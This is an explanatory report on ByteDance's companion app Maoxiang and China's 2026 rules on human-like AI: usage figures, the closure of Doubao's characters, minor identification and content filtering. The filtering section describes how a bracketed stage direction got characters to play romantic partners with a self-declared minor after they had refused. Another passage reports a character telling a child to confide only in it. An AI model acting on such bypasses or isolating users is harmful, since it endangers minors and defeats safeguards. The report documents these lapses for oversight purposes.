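# Maoxiang, ByteDance's AI companion app, and the safety of role-play chatbots in China

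## What Maoxiang is and how many people use it

Maoxiang (猫箱, literally "cat box") is a Chinese AI companion app, where people talk and role-play with artificial characters for company, romance or shared fiction rather than to get a task done. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released it in March 2024. Its best-known American counterpart is Character.AI, and its closest Chinese rival is MiniMax's Xingye. Maoxiang is small beside ByteDance's other products, but it became more important in July 2026, when China's first national rules on human-like AI services took effect. ByteDance then closed the user-made characters in Doubao, its general assistant, and directed their owners to Maoxiang, according to The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone*. Public information about the app comes mainly from market trackers, app-store text and press interviews.

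### What a user does

New users either pick a character that someone else has written or write their own, giving it an identity, a temperament and a past. Users can also set how it looks and sounds, Feng reports in *China’s AI giants cosy up to virtual companions*. The business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) carried a fuller description in October 2026, in DT Business Observer's article *字节最没存在感APP，年轻人抢着充钱*. Users call their creations *zai* (崽), a word for a child or a cub. They flirt or quarrel with them, or act out a ready-made plot, by text or voice. The app also generates social-media posts and diary entries in the character's name, and can rewrite a conversation as chapters of a novel.

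In 虎嗅网's *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026), a columnist for the product managers' site Woshipm compares Maoxiang to an endless interactive novel with the reader as its hero. In an ordinary romance game, writers script every branch beforehand and the player chooses among a few. Maoxiang users can type anything, and can go back and rework a scene that disappoints them. That freedom is also the root of the safety problem, because reviewers and parents can't read the story in advance as they could a finished script.

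Basic chat is free, with advertisements. Membership costs 25 yuan a month, roughly $3.50. According to the app-store description, as reproduced by the product directory Mergeek, members get a "smart mode" with livelier characters, longer daily voice calls, and replies that do not slow down at peak hours. Users can also buy a currency called cat food (猫粮), at 100 units to the yuan, and spend it on novel chapters, characters' posts, exclusive plotlines and more advanced modes.

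DT Business Observer interviewed three long-term users about their spending. One, aged 30, talked to her characters for several hours on working days and for up to ten on days off. She spent nearly 500 yuan in October 2025, and once bought 400 chapters of fiction at 0.98 yuan each. Another, a student preparing for postgraduate entrance exams, remembered few ads in 2024, but later an ad could interrupt her every two or three minutes unless she paid. Three enthusiasts cannot represent the whole user base. The same outlet reports that more than half of users are female, 43.4 percent are over 35, and a noticeable group was born after 2000.

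By contrast, people open Doubao to look something up or draft a document, and leave when they are done. It also hosted characters until July 2026, but users could do less with them. Doubao is much bigger, with 382 million monthly users in May 2026 according to the tracking firm QuestMobile. The Next Web estimates that the dedicated companion apps are roughly 80 times smaller. The two products are closer in time spent. Analysys Qianfan, another tracker, measured 14.8 minutes a day per Maoxiang user in July 2026 and 11.6 per Doubao user. These averages hide the heavy users. If one person talks for ten hours on a holiday and 45 others use the app for two minutes each, the average is 15 minutes.

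### How a character works

Going by users' and reporters' descriptions, Maoxiang seems to work the way other role-play chatbots do. Suppose a user creates a retired swordsman who lives alone in the mountains, distrusts visitors and once lost a brother. The app stores this description as text. When the user types "I knock at your door", the app combines the description, any earlier conversation and the new line, in that order, into one document. It passes the document to a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of writing to predict what text comes next. The model continues the document with something a wary old swordsman would plausibly say to a stranger, and the app displays that as the reply.

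The same model can produce a schoolteacher or a vampire, depending on the description at the top of the document, so users can create characters freely without anyone training a new model. The "smart mode" presumably means a stronger model, or one that receives a longer document, but the app-store text does not name any model.

A language model of this type retains nothing between replies. It works only from the text it is given, which has a maximum length, so after some weeks of conversation the opening scenes no longer fit. Developers therefore keep separate notes (the user has a sister, the swordsman has promised a lesson at dawn) and insert them above the recent conversation. Any details from the earlier scenes that the notes omit are lost. Maoxiang evidently stores something similar, because one interviewee told DT Business Observer that the only membership benefit she valued was being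 able to see a character's memory.

Memory is central to both the appeal of these apps and a common complaint about them. In a small user survey by the research firm Jiuqian, "being remembered, accompanied and understood" was the leading attraction of Maoxiang, at 17 percent. The AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *China’s AI Companions Struggle to Turn Intimacy Into Industry* (2025) lists chatbots that forget past conversations or mix up the details among the reasons people give up on companion apps.

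The remaining component is filtering, which checks the user's message before the model receives it and the model's reply before the user sees it. A message that fails may disappear, or the app may substitute an answer that staff wrote in advance. The same Caixin digest describes checks on both sides, and prepared answers for sensitive subjects, as current practice among Chinese companion apps. The crudest filter is a list of forbidden words. KrASIA's *Emotional companion apps stumble after early hype*, a translation of reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, describes a major, unnamed app whose team banned the Mandarin for "take off". Users who wrote about taking off a hat then had their conversations blocked or their accounts suspended.

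### Users and downloads since 2024

In May 2024, two months after its release, Maoxiang ranked third by downloads among Chinese companion apps, according to Feng, who does not name the firm that tracked the downloads. Diandian, a firm that estimates app traffic, found that Maoxiang's monthly active users (the accounts or devices that open an app in a given month) grew rapidly through 2024 and then fell steadily through 2025. By its estimate, the number peaked a little above 3 million but has been between 1 and 2 million for most of the app's life.

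The sharpest change came in the first months of 2025, when downloads fell much faster than daily use. Diandian's estimates, as reported by KrASIA, put iOS downloads at 2.64 million in January and 610,000 in May, a drop of 77 percent. Over the same months, the number of people opening the app each day fell from 590,000 to 490,000, a drop of 17 percent.

Maoxiang had 4.7 million monthly users in December 2025, according to the tracker Aicpb.com, whose figure The Next Web took from the magazine Sixth Tone. The Next Web also reports roughly 3.9 million for June 2026, down from a peak above 6 million, but does not name the tracker.

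The firms behind these numbers are plainly not measuring the same thing, so combining their figures gives no good reason to believe that Maoxiang recovered strongly in late 2025 and then slumped. Diandian's all-time peak is about half the peak in The Next Web, and lower than the December figure from Aicpb.com. The gaps for Doubao are also wide. QuestMobile had it at 382 million monthly users in May 2026, while Xsignal's series, as reported by 杜 and 罗 (2026) in *AI App月报*, had it above 500 million in every month from March to July. A change within one firm's series is informative, but a difference between two firms' totals may reflect only their methods.

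A more favorable account appeared in June 2026, when the product head, who goes by Xiyuan (西原), left ByteDance to found a start-up. He had taken over Maoxiang in April 2025 from Liang Chenqi, who also left to start a company. According to ITBear's *字节Flow部门AI产品负责人西原离职创业，猫箱成绩亮眼，AI创业潮再添新军* (2026), the app had on the order of a million daily users, led its domestic competitors and earned a positive return on investment. DT Business Observer attributes the claims of growth and first place to Xiyuan himself, who was raising money at the time.

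A million daily users is hard to reconcile with Diandian's monthly figure of 1 to 2 million, because the average user would have to open the app on at least half the days of the month. QuestMobile found in the first half of 2024 that people used the mainstream companion apps on fewer than five days a month. At that rate, an app with a million daily users would have more than 6 million monthly users. Diandian's figure may leave out part of the Android audience, the remaining users may open the app unusually often, or the claim of a million daily users may be too high.

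The most recent account is an October 2026 article in DT Business Observer, which reports that Diandian's monthly figure for Maoxiang had been nearly stable for about a year. The article mentions no jump after 15 July, when Doubao's characters stopped working. This is weak evidence that no large number of Doubao's users moved to Maoxiang and stayed.

One widely available statistic is best left out of the series because it may not be about Maoxiang. Caixin Global, citing QuestMobile, reports that Xingye and a ByteDance app called BagelBell each lost more than 12 percent of their monthly users in the year to June 2025. The description resembles Maoxiang, since BagelBell is an app for designing characters and telling interactive stories, and Xingye is a natural app to compare it with. But ByteDance had used the name before. OODA Loop's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Quietly Launched 4 Generative AI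 Apps*, summarising a Forbes investigation, describes BagelBell as an app for people outside China that generated branching fiction using OpenAI's GPT. AI CERTs' *ByteDance AI quietly scales global apps strategy* dates the Forbes story to January 2024, before Maoxiang existed. I suspect Caixin is using BagelBell as an English name for Maoxiang, but none of these outlets equates the two.

 The 12 percent figure is therefore not safe to use for Maoxiang, although it points the same way as Diandian's.

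### Why users left and revenue grew

Most explanations of the 2025 decline come from people in the industry who spoke to 36Kr about apps they did not name, so they apply to Maoxiang only by analogy. Of these explanations, the cost of advertising best fits Maoxiang's own numbers. In 2024 companies relied on advertising to grow. Some aimed for a million daily users, and one product reportedly spent an eight-figure sum in dollars on marketing every quarter. An employee at one app told 36Kr that the return on investment had "never once been positive". A leading app later cut its marketing by nearly 90 percent.

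If ByteDance made a similar cut, downloads would fall sharply and daily use would fall less, which is the pattern in Diandian's data. ITBear reports a company policy against investing heavily in standalone AI products other than Doubao. Xingye's downloads fell about as steeply over the same months, which is also evidence against a cause specific to Maoxiang.

Many of the users who came through the advertising did not stay. At one of the unnamed apps in 36Kr's report, the share of new users who came back the next day reached 50 percent during heavy marketing, then fell to between 20 and 30 percent. The newspaper Economic Observer, in 虎嗅网's *你的AI对象,要被强制“下线”了* (2026), puts the ceiling at about 30 percent for companion products that exclude sexual content. Nobody has published the equivalent rate for Maoxiang, but two of DT Business Observer's three interviewees had left it. The student found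 that the characters' prose had gone flat and moved to Google's Gemini. The 30-year-old left after the app confused the sender and recipient of a simulated text message and customer service ignored her request for a 2-yuan refund. Before leaving, she paid someone about 200 yuan to export her novels.

The complaint that too few people pay applies less to Maoxiang. Sensor Tower ranked it first by revenue among generative AI apps on iOS in China in the first quarter of 2026. Sensor Tower estimates the app's total iOS purchases at more than $22 million, not counting any Android or advertising income. DT Business Observer calculated that Maoxiang earned about five times as much iOS revenue per monthly user in August 2026 as Jimeng, ByteDance's image and video generator.

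The ranking makes Maoxiang look stronger than it is, because Doubao had barely begun to charge. Maoxiang's revenue of $22 million since March 2024 comes to less than a million dollars a month, and it has to cover computing costs, which the Economic Observer reports climb steeply once an app adds voice and images to text. Xiyuan's positive return on investment may refer only to advertising, as the phrase often does in the app business. If so, it leaves out computing costs.

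Revenue rose while the number of users fell. DT Business Observer attributes this partly to more advertisements and more things to pay for, and partly to small payments. According to Diandian's data, the one-yuan packet of cat food brings in more than membership does. DT Business Observer also says that users who had put months and hundreds of yuan into a character were the least willing to abandon it. The third interviewee, after nearly two years, was as dissatisfied with the app as the two who had left, but she planned to keep buying chapters because she could not bear to part with a few favourite characters.

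## When a chatbot counts as a companion under Chinese law

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July. They create a legal category, the anthropomorphic interaction service, whose providers have duties in addition to those in China's earlier AI regulations.

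### The definition and three test cases

Article 2 covers services that use AI, are open to the public in mainland China, and simulate the personality, thinking and communication style of a natural person (a human being, as opposed to a company). They must also provide sustained emotional interaction, including care, companionship and support, by text, image, audio or video. The wording is from シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text. It agrees with the Chinese phrases in an August article by People's Daily Overseas Edition (2026), *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*.

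Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt only if they involve no sustained emotional interaction. The rules therefore still apply to a romantic chatbot that a company calls a study aid.

The Interim Measures have no exemption for fiction or games, though Maoxiang could argue that it offers interactive fiction rather than companionship. Article 2 applies to the service on offer, even if someone who plays through a detective plot once may form no attachment to its characters, and Maoxiang plainly offers lasting relationships as well. ByteDance seems to accept that the Measures cover the app. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports from July of two-hour reminders and restrictions on minors in Maoxiang.

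Doubao's general assistant is exempt, but users could also create a character and give it a clone of their own voice, as 冯 (2026), in *拟人化互动服务之变*, found when testing the app for the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily. A partner created this way that the user talks to every evening meets the definition as clearly as anything in Maoxiang. Although the user wrote the character, the duties fall on ByteDance because it provides the service. A user-made character that only corrects English grammar would still be exempt.

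The hardest case is a writing assistant that becomes a confidant. Suppose a woman uses one to edit job applications, mentions her divorce, and gets a kind reply. That single exchange is not sustained interaction, but if she comes back every night for three months to talk about the divorce, the interaction is both sustained and emotional, and the exemption for work assistants no longer applies. It is less clear that an assistant with no name or past simulates a natural person. Article 2 also leaves open whether regulators should judge a service by its design or by how people use it. If they judge it by use, the same product could be a companion for one customer and a tool for another, and the provider could tell which only by monitoring their conversations.

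Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, told 冯 that the key word is "sustained". In Zhang's view, a tool breaks the rules if it quietly adds emotional memory and gradually becomes a companion. That covers a feature the company chose to add, but not a user who starts confiding in a plain assistant. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* finds no clear way to classify products that blur the line between tool and companion.

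The draft that the CAC (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) released for comment on 27 December 2025 had a broader definition, covering any product that simulated human personality and interacted emotionally with people. It did not contain the word "sustained" or the list of exempt services, so it might have covered a customer-service bot that apologised warmly for a lost parcel. In February, Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, warned of heavy compliance burdens for makers of chatbots as well as companions. The final text removes much of that burden from ordinary assistants. It keeps other parts of the draft, including the user thresholds for a safety assessment and an alert after two hours of use, both described in Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026).

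### What providers must do

The most unusual duty concerns emotional dependence, which the Interim Measures do not define. This report uses the term for reliance on a chatbot strong enough to harm the user's interests or real relationships. Under Article 8, providers may not cater excessively to users and induce emotional dependence or addiction, damaging their real relationships. Just Security treats damage to relationships as an alternative to dependence, so either would be a violation. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) reproduces the Chinese wording, in which the damage reads more naturally as a result of the dependence. On that reading, a regulator would have to show both.

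Article 10 has no such condition. It forbids companies to make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. A company's goals are hard to prove from outside, and the best evidence would probably be internal documents or the targets it sets for its product team.

Article 8 also bans emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. This would presumably include a character threatening to leave unless the user buys a gift. Article 19 requires the provider to stop the service when a user asks to leave, so a character may not prolong the conversation by pleading with the user to stay.

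Providers must tell every user that they are talking to an AI. They must also issue a reminder after two hours of use. This reminder is required only for users who show signs of dependence, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), but for everyone, according to Just Security.

The text supports the broader reading. One sentence of Article 18 requires the provider to remind users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction that an AI wrote what they are reading, using a pop-up or something equally prominent. The next sentence requires a reminder to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use, and does not mention dependence. Latham & Watkins apply the dependence condition to both reminders, but it belongs only to the first. An adult who chats for seven hours without a break should therefore see three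 time reminders, dependent or not, though the provider does not have to end the session.

If a user becomes extremely distressed, the service must generate calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows an intention to kill or harm themselves, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. This is one reason Article 12 requires providers to collect these contacts at registration.

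The strictest rules concern minors. Adults may still have virtual partners, but no provider may offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, even with a parent's permission. For other anthropomorphic services, children under 14 need a guardian's consent. Providers must take effective measures to identify minors, then either switch them to a restricted version of the app, called minor mode, or take other measures that the state prescribes. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block particular characters and limit spending.

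Providers must also assess the safety of their service and send a report to the provincial branch of the CAC. They must do so at launch, when they add anthropomorphic features, when new technology changes the service substantially, and when the service reaches either 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Maoxiang's lowest published estimate is about 1 million monthly users, ten times the monthly threshold, so it would still qualify if only a tenth of them used it for company. The same threshold was equal to about one in 3,800 of Doubao's users.

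The assessment covers users' ages, time spent and crisis handling, among other things. Just Security points out that it has no separate heading for emotional dependence, which can appear only indirectly, for example through the data on time spent. The Interim Measures do not require anyone to publish the report, so outsiders can't use it to check whether Maoxiang has complied.

Algorithm filing is a separate duty under rules from 2022. App stores must check both the assessment and the filing, and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. For a large company, removal is a far greater threat than the fines, which run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or a refusal to correct a violation, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for harm to someone's life or health. Maoxiang takes in roughly the 200,000 yuan maximum in a day from iOS purchases, based on Sensor Tower's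 estimate of its total revenue. Other laws can carry their own penalties.

Regulators had begun to act against companion apps before July. 冯 reports that EchoMe, a companion app, left the app stores after the newspaper found sexual content and a youth mode that users could skip, and the local regulator told the company to make changes. On 20 July the CAC announced a campaign against problems including characters that produce suggestive or vulgar content. By late August, People's Daily Overseas Edition found that several apps, including EVE and MoMood, required adults to enter a name, an identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. These cases concern sexual content and age checks, which are much easier to assess than whether a design induces dependence.

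### The argument over emotional dependence

Most rules on chatbots aim at particular dangerous outputs, such as encouragement of suicide. Just Security argues that dependence deserves regulation in its own right. Together with points from Chinese scholars, the case runs as follows:

1. People who talk for long periods to a patient, agreeable character can come to rely on it.
2. This reliance can harm them even if every individual reply is harmless.
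3. The provider chooses the features that encourage reliance, and may profit from them.
4. Telling users that the character is a machine does not reliably prevent it.
5. Regulators should therefore restrict designs that induce dependence, for adults as well as children, before an acute harm occurs.

Two surveys offer fair evidence that people confide in chatbots. Tencent's research institute surveyed 2,903 Chinese internet users aged 18 to 40, according to the news site Huanqiu. When they had thoughts that were hard to tell another person, 56.0 percent confided in an AI and 14.4 percent in a human. Because the question covered only those hard-to-share thoughts, the result does not show that AI is replacing ordinary conversation. A 2025 survey of more than 8,500 schoolchildren, led by Sun Hongyan of the China Youth and Children Research Center, found that nearly half turned to AI when something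 troubled them.

Evidence that the reliance itself does harm is much weaker. People's Daily Overseas Edition describes a boy who began talking to an AI before he started school. His mother said he lost interest in playing outside, became irritable and confided less in his family. She blamed the AI's constant agreement, but one family's account can't rule out other causes. According to Just Security, about a fifth of the children in the 2025 survey preferred chatting only with AI to talking with real people. A single survey can't show whether chatbots drew them away from their friends or whether children with few friends turned to chatbots.

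The point about disclosure is plausible. Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, told the newspaper that children may gradually stop caring whether they are talking to a machine and care more about getting a response. If so, an "AI" label adds nothing to what they already know. The spending of Maoxiang's most attached users suggests that the commercial incentive is also real.

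One objection is that adults should decide for themselves whom or what to love. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a comparison based on the December draft, finds this assumption behind American regulation, which leaves the form of the relationship to the user and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their place in a network of human relationships. The final rules still leave adults free to have an AI partner. They limit what the company may do to keep users attached, and an adult can hardly object to those limits on grounds of autonomy if the company is manipulating them. A rule that leads companies to withdraw characters from adults altogether is harder to defend.

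Companions may also relieve loneliness. Just Security itself cites research in which even brief exchanges with a chatbot eased it, and the earlier studies that Yuan and colleagues review include reports of emotional support as well as of dependence and social withdrawal. The same person can feel better after a conversation and still see less of their friends over a year as the habit takes up their time. Short studies can't weigh the immediate benefit against the later harm. Article 6 of the Interim Measures recognises some of this benefit by encouraging companionship services for the elderly.

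The most serious practical objection to the rules is that they are vague, so a provider can't tell when comfort becomes dependence. Someone who talks to a character for three hours a night may be isolated by it, or may be bedridden and glad of the company. Zhang told 冯 that platforms have no measurable standard for induced addiction or for when a staff member should step in. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also find that the core concepts need work, and propose a general definition backed by a list. When the rules took effect, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told 郭 that supporting standards were still needed. Until such standards exist, a cautious company has reason to remove more than the law forbids.

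### How Doubao closed its characters

冯 reports that Doubao announced the closure on the evening of 3 July, giving users 12 days' notice. Just Security puts the notice at ten days, but Yuan and colleagues cite a 4 July news report of it, so the earlier date is right. Users could no longer talk to their characters after 15 July, but they could view and save the characters' details and old conversations until 15 October, after which Doubao would no longer display or restore them. According to Yuan and colleagues, Doubao announced only that ByteDance would handle the data under its privacy policy, although some accounts describe this as permanent deletion.

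Alibaba's assistant Qwen also closed its characters on 15 July, although one notice gave 10 July as the date for user-made characters. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its characters on 30 June. Both companies told users to save their conversations beforehand, and neither is known to have offered a period for retrieving them afterwards.

ByteDance's notice named Maoxiang as a place to create new characters but did not promise to move existing ones. Reports conflict on whether users could export their conversations. The notice suggested screenshots or text export, while one user complained that Doubao had no export option. Either way, users had to move any character themselves, by pasting its description into Maoxiang and perhaps adding a summary of its memories. They could not transfer the notes Doubao had kept or the model that had produced the familiar replies. Article 16 entitles users to copy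 their chat records but does not require a format that another app can read.

Yuan and colleagues give the best account of what this was like for users. They studied discussions on the social network RedNote between 10 April and 10 August 2026. Keyword searches produced 4,035 posts with images, which a language model narrowed to 1,556 relevant ones. The model matched the researchers' judgment on 94.5 percent of 200 test posts. The researchers then drew 120 posts at random, within quotas for date, length and number of comments. By the time they collected the discussions, 31 posts had disappeared. They hand-coded the remaining 89 threads, which contained 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies.

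Many users tried to rebuild their characters elsewhere, and some succeeded. One user could still talk naturally with a transferred companion about details of their earlier conversations. Another found that the new version behaved so differently that it felt like losing a lover a second time. Some considered running a model at home, though one of them had no computer. People also shared export tools and tutorials.

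They also argued about Maoxiang. Some called users who moved there traitors. Others proposed flooding the app with bad reviews to pressure ByteDance, and Maoxiang users protested that this would hurt people who had nothing to do with the closure. One poster argued that the law could not have forced Doubao to act, since Maoxiang was still open, and suspected ByteDance of steering users there for commercial reasons. A commenter replied that Maoxiang had its own safeguards and was meant for role-play.

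The study can't settle that dispute because it records only what users believed, and they had no access to ByteDance's deliberations. People who post about a loss may also differ from those who accept it quietly, and 14 of the 34 posts sampled from after the closure disappeared. Yuan and colleagues therefore don't claim that the Interim Measures caused any company's decision.

Other evidence suggests the law was the main reason, although Doubao's notice mentioned only an adjustment to its functions. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all withdrew similar features within about two weeks of one another, and Alibaba and Tencent had nothing to gain from sending users to Maoxiang. Zhang told Feng (冯) that platforms had too many user-made characters to check each one, so they closed access to them to be safe. Tian Feng, who runs a private research institute, thought that separating these characters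 from the main app was the cheapest way to comply.

The Interim Measures did not require ByteDance to close the feature. Under Article 2, whether a service is covered depends on sustained emotional interaction, regardless of who wrote the character, and the ban on virtual partners applies only to minors. ByteDance could have kept the feature for adults by checking ages and reviewing characters, as it has to do in Maoxiang.

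## How Maoxiang identifies minors and reviews content

To protect teenagers, Maoxiang has to identify users under 18 and restrict what their accounts can do. It also has to control what characters say to users of any age. The legal scholar Liu Xiaochun finds in *从限制到调控* (2025) that China's modes for minors depend on identification, restricted permissions and tools for parents, and that people still question how well these modes work. Maoxiang's stated restrictions are strict, but its identification of minors has been weak.

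### The written policy

*The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the privacy policies and terms of service of six romantic AI platforms, three Chinese (Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao) and three Western (Replika, Nomi and Grok's character Ani). Two researchers coded all the documents independently, and their colleagues checked passages and discussed the doubtful ones. Maoxiang's privacy policy was dated 2 December 2025 and its terms 4 November 2025, so both are older than the Interim Measures. The researchers studied what the companies promise but did not test whether the apps keep those promises.

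Of the six apps, Maoxiang had the strictest written rules for minors. Once it identifies a user as a minor, the account can't like, create, comment, share, top up or spend. A minor who has completed real-name verification can't leave minor mode before turning 18. The written rules for Replika and Nomi only limit the apps to adults and allow the companies to delete underage accounts.

These rules contain little detail about how Maoxiang identifies minors. ByteDance updated the privacy policy on 15 July 2026, the day the Interim Measures began to require effective identification. According to Just Security, the new version still states that the platform "may" require age verification. A user can trigger minor mode by saying they are underage. Otherwise, the user or a guardian has to turn it on.

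ByteDance had reason to know the problem well because its Douyin subsidiary helped draft the Cyber Security Association of China's guideline on providing generative AI to minors, which took effect in December 2025. MiniMax also helped draft it.

### Finding out who is a minor

方, 吴 and 杨 (2026) report that 25.3 percent of Chinese minors interact with AI or virtual assistants.

On 14 July, Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互* (2026) reported a test of ten companion apps, including Maoxiang. Only Zhumengdao and talkmaker had a way to check a minor's identity. Maoxiang and most of the others showed new users a pop-up suggesting minor mode, then let them in with a code sent to a phone, without asking for an age, a guardian or an emergency contact.

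Two days later, Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026) found that a new user could still start using Maoxiang without an identity check, though the app did look for signs in conversations that a user was a minor. One user mentioned growing taller and being 170 cm, and received a warning about a risk involving minors. The reporter got the same warning after claiming to be 13 in a chat with a character, but could close it and continue.

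That is a weak response to a user who has just said they are 13. Role-play makes such clues harder to interpret, since an adult writing a school story may type "I'm thirteen" as a character's line, and an app that locked every such account would lock out adults. Zhumengdao handles this better. When the Southern Metropolis Daily reporter claimed to be a 12-year-old student, the app immediately asked for real-name verification, which an adult can pass but a child using their own details can't.

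Maoxiang may have tightened its checks by August. 羊城派's *初中生4个账号养“恋人”，情绪搭子“降智”像在收割，实测AI情感陪伴App* (2026) tested eight apps without naming them, and two required an identity check for adult mode. One of the two is probably Maoxiang, because it offered minors the same four characters that Just Security lists for Maoxiang: an English teacher, a physics teacher, a homework helper and an interpreter of classical texts. New users of this app had to confirm they were over 18 before they could use its search and character-creation features.

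Neither app required a face scan. Checking a name and identity number can show that the details belong to an adult, but not that the adult is the one using the phone. A schoolgirl told 羊城派 that she had three adult accounts on a different app, in the names of her father, mother and sister, without her parents' knowledge.

Children can also get past the check with a borrowed identity card or a purchased account. 观察者网's *13岁女孩花3万元玩乙游* (2026) describes a 13-year-old in Ningbo who used someone else's identity card to join a romance game for adults. She spent more than 7,000 yuan in three months. After her mother took control of the account, she bought another that had already passed verification, and her total spending reached nearly 30,000 yuan. A companion app that checks identity without a face scan has the same weakness. A face scan at registration would stop a child from signing up with only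 a borrowed identity number. To stop the sale of verified accounts, the app would have to repeat the scan later, which means collecting more biometric data from adults too.

### What minor mode restricts

The restrictions that Zhan and colleagues quote do not mention talking to characters. The test on 14 July exposed this gap when the reporter, using Maoxiang's minor mode, asked a character called 007 to be their father. The character agreed and told the reporter to share their private thoughts only with it from then on. The ban on virtual relatives for minors took effect the next day, so this did not breach it. But telling a child to confide in nobody else is close to the harm the Interim Measures are meant to prevent.

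By 16 July, minor mode no longer offered the romances and adventures that attract people to Maoxiang. Beijing Daily found that the home page still displayed tutoring characters, including an English teacher called Brian and a head of physics called Lao Xu. But when the reporter tried to talk to them, the app replied that the function was unavailable in minor mode. Just Security cites a Beijing Daily investigation when it says that four characters remained, but does not mention that they would not open. In the August test, the app that was probably Maoxiang did let minors talk to the four tutors. ByteDance may have disabled all chat in minor mode when the rules took effect and restored the tutors later, or a temporary fault may have blocked them in July.

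Maoxiang's restrictions on minors can be strict and still miss many of them, because they apply only to accounts that the app knows belong to minors. Suppose 100 teenagers join, ten admit their age, and parents switch on minor mode for another five. The other 85 would get the adult version.

Such severe restrictions may make minors harder to detect, because they give teenagers a strong reason to lie about their age, and a system that relies on self-declaration has few ways to catch them. A teenager who answers honestly loses access to nearly every character and, once verified, can't change the answer until adulthood. Users told Beijing Daily that after they selected "under 18", characters they had talked to for a long time disappeared from their profiles.

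### A 15-year-old with a parent's phone number

Suppose a 15-year-old boy joined Maoxiang in mid-July 2026 using his mother's phone number and the verification code sent to it. If he closed the pop-up suggesting minor mode, the app would treat him as an adult. He could then choose a girlfriend from the public characters, although the Interim Measures forbid providers from offering him one.

A week later he told her that he was 15 and hoped to grow taller. If the app detected this clue to his age, it displayed a warning, which he also closed. After two hours he saw a reminder to watch the time, which the app shows to users of every age, but he could keep talking past midnight. The filters on sexual content were also the same as for an adult, so they might block an explicit scene and allow a kiss. The ban on spending did not apply to him, and his best protection against a large bill was that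 his mother might notice the payments.

If she found the app and turned on minor mode, he would lose his AI girlfriend and the ability to spend money. But the rule against leaving minor mode before 18 covers minors whose identity the app has verified, and it had not verified his. He could also start again with another adult's number.

If Maoxiang is the app in the 羊城派 test, he would have faced an identity check if he had joined in August. Entering his own details would have put him in minor mode until he turned 18. If he had entered his mother's details instead, he would have passed the check, and the company would have had a record of him as an adult and less reason to act on later clues that he was a minor.

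### How Maoxiang reviews characters and conversations

Zhan and colleagues report that all the platforms they studied except Nomi say they may delete or block content that breaks the rules, suspend or close accounts, and cooperate with the authorities. These platforms describe the prohibited content broadly, as unlawful or inappropriate. The Interim Measures are more specific, banning obscene and violent material among other things.

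Of the six, only Maoxiang specifies where it may send content for review, naming "third-party content review providers". The phrase could cover automated screening as well as human readers. Either way, users can't assume that what they write to a character stays within ByteDance's systems.

Reviewing user-made characters before publication catches descriptions that are openly sexual or give the character's age as 14. It can't catch what happens later, so the provider also has to check conversations, including those with characters that users keep private. Tian Feng, the research-institute head who commented on Doubao's closure, told 冯 that Shanghai's regulator had removed 14,000 characters that broke the rules. He took this as proof of a systematic gap in platforms' own review.

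Southern Metropolis Daily demonstrated one way to get past the filters. Characters on several apps refused when a reporter posing as a minor asked them to be a boyfriend. The reporter then typed a stage direction in brackets, saying that time had passed and the two had developed feelings for each other. The characters accepted this and carried on as lovers. A language model treats the bracketed line as part of the story it has to continue, and a filter that checks messages one at a time would treat it as a harmless sentence about two people getting to know each other. The newspaper names PinkTalk and two other apps in describing this trick, but not Maoxiang, so it is unknown whether it worked there.

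The company's own suggestions also influence what people write, so the romantic content comes partly from the platform. 羊城派 found that the character-creation page in the adult mode of the app, which was probably Maoxiang, offered roles such as "your jealous husband" and a theme of taking a lover by force. These suggestions are not necessarily illegal for adults, but a 15-year-old in adult mode receives them too.

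For all users, Maoxiang's terms allow it to add labels or watermarks to AI-generated content. The terms also require users to mark such content when they share it and forbid them from removing the labels. These rules mainly protect people who come across the text or images elsewhere.

The two-hour reminder was in place by 16 July, according to Beijing Daily. Southern Metropolis Daily saw no reminder on Maoxiang during its earlier test, but it does not say how long each session lasted. When the newspaper tested how the apps' minor modes responded to extreme distress, only Zhumengdao displayed a crisis line, while Maoxiang and the rest offered simple comfort. That result also predates the duty to intervene in a crisis.

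### The pressure over sexual content

Many users of companion apps want sexual conversations, which Chinese law forbids companies from providing. MiniMax's first companion app, Glow, left several app stores in April 2023 over pornographic content. Its product manager said 80 percent of users would have suggestive or explicit conversations with the characters they had made, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*.

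In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned Zhumengdao for generating vulgar and suggestive content that harmed minors. A summons (约谈) is a formal meeting at which officials tell a company what to fix. A year later, the app had the best age detection and crisis response in the Southern Metropolis Daily test, though nothing shows that the summons was the cause. Its minor mode still allowed romance. A character called the "praise simulator" agreed to be the reporter's partner and told them to announce it to everyone the next day.

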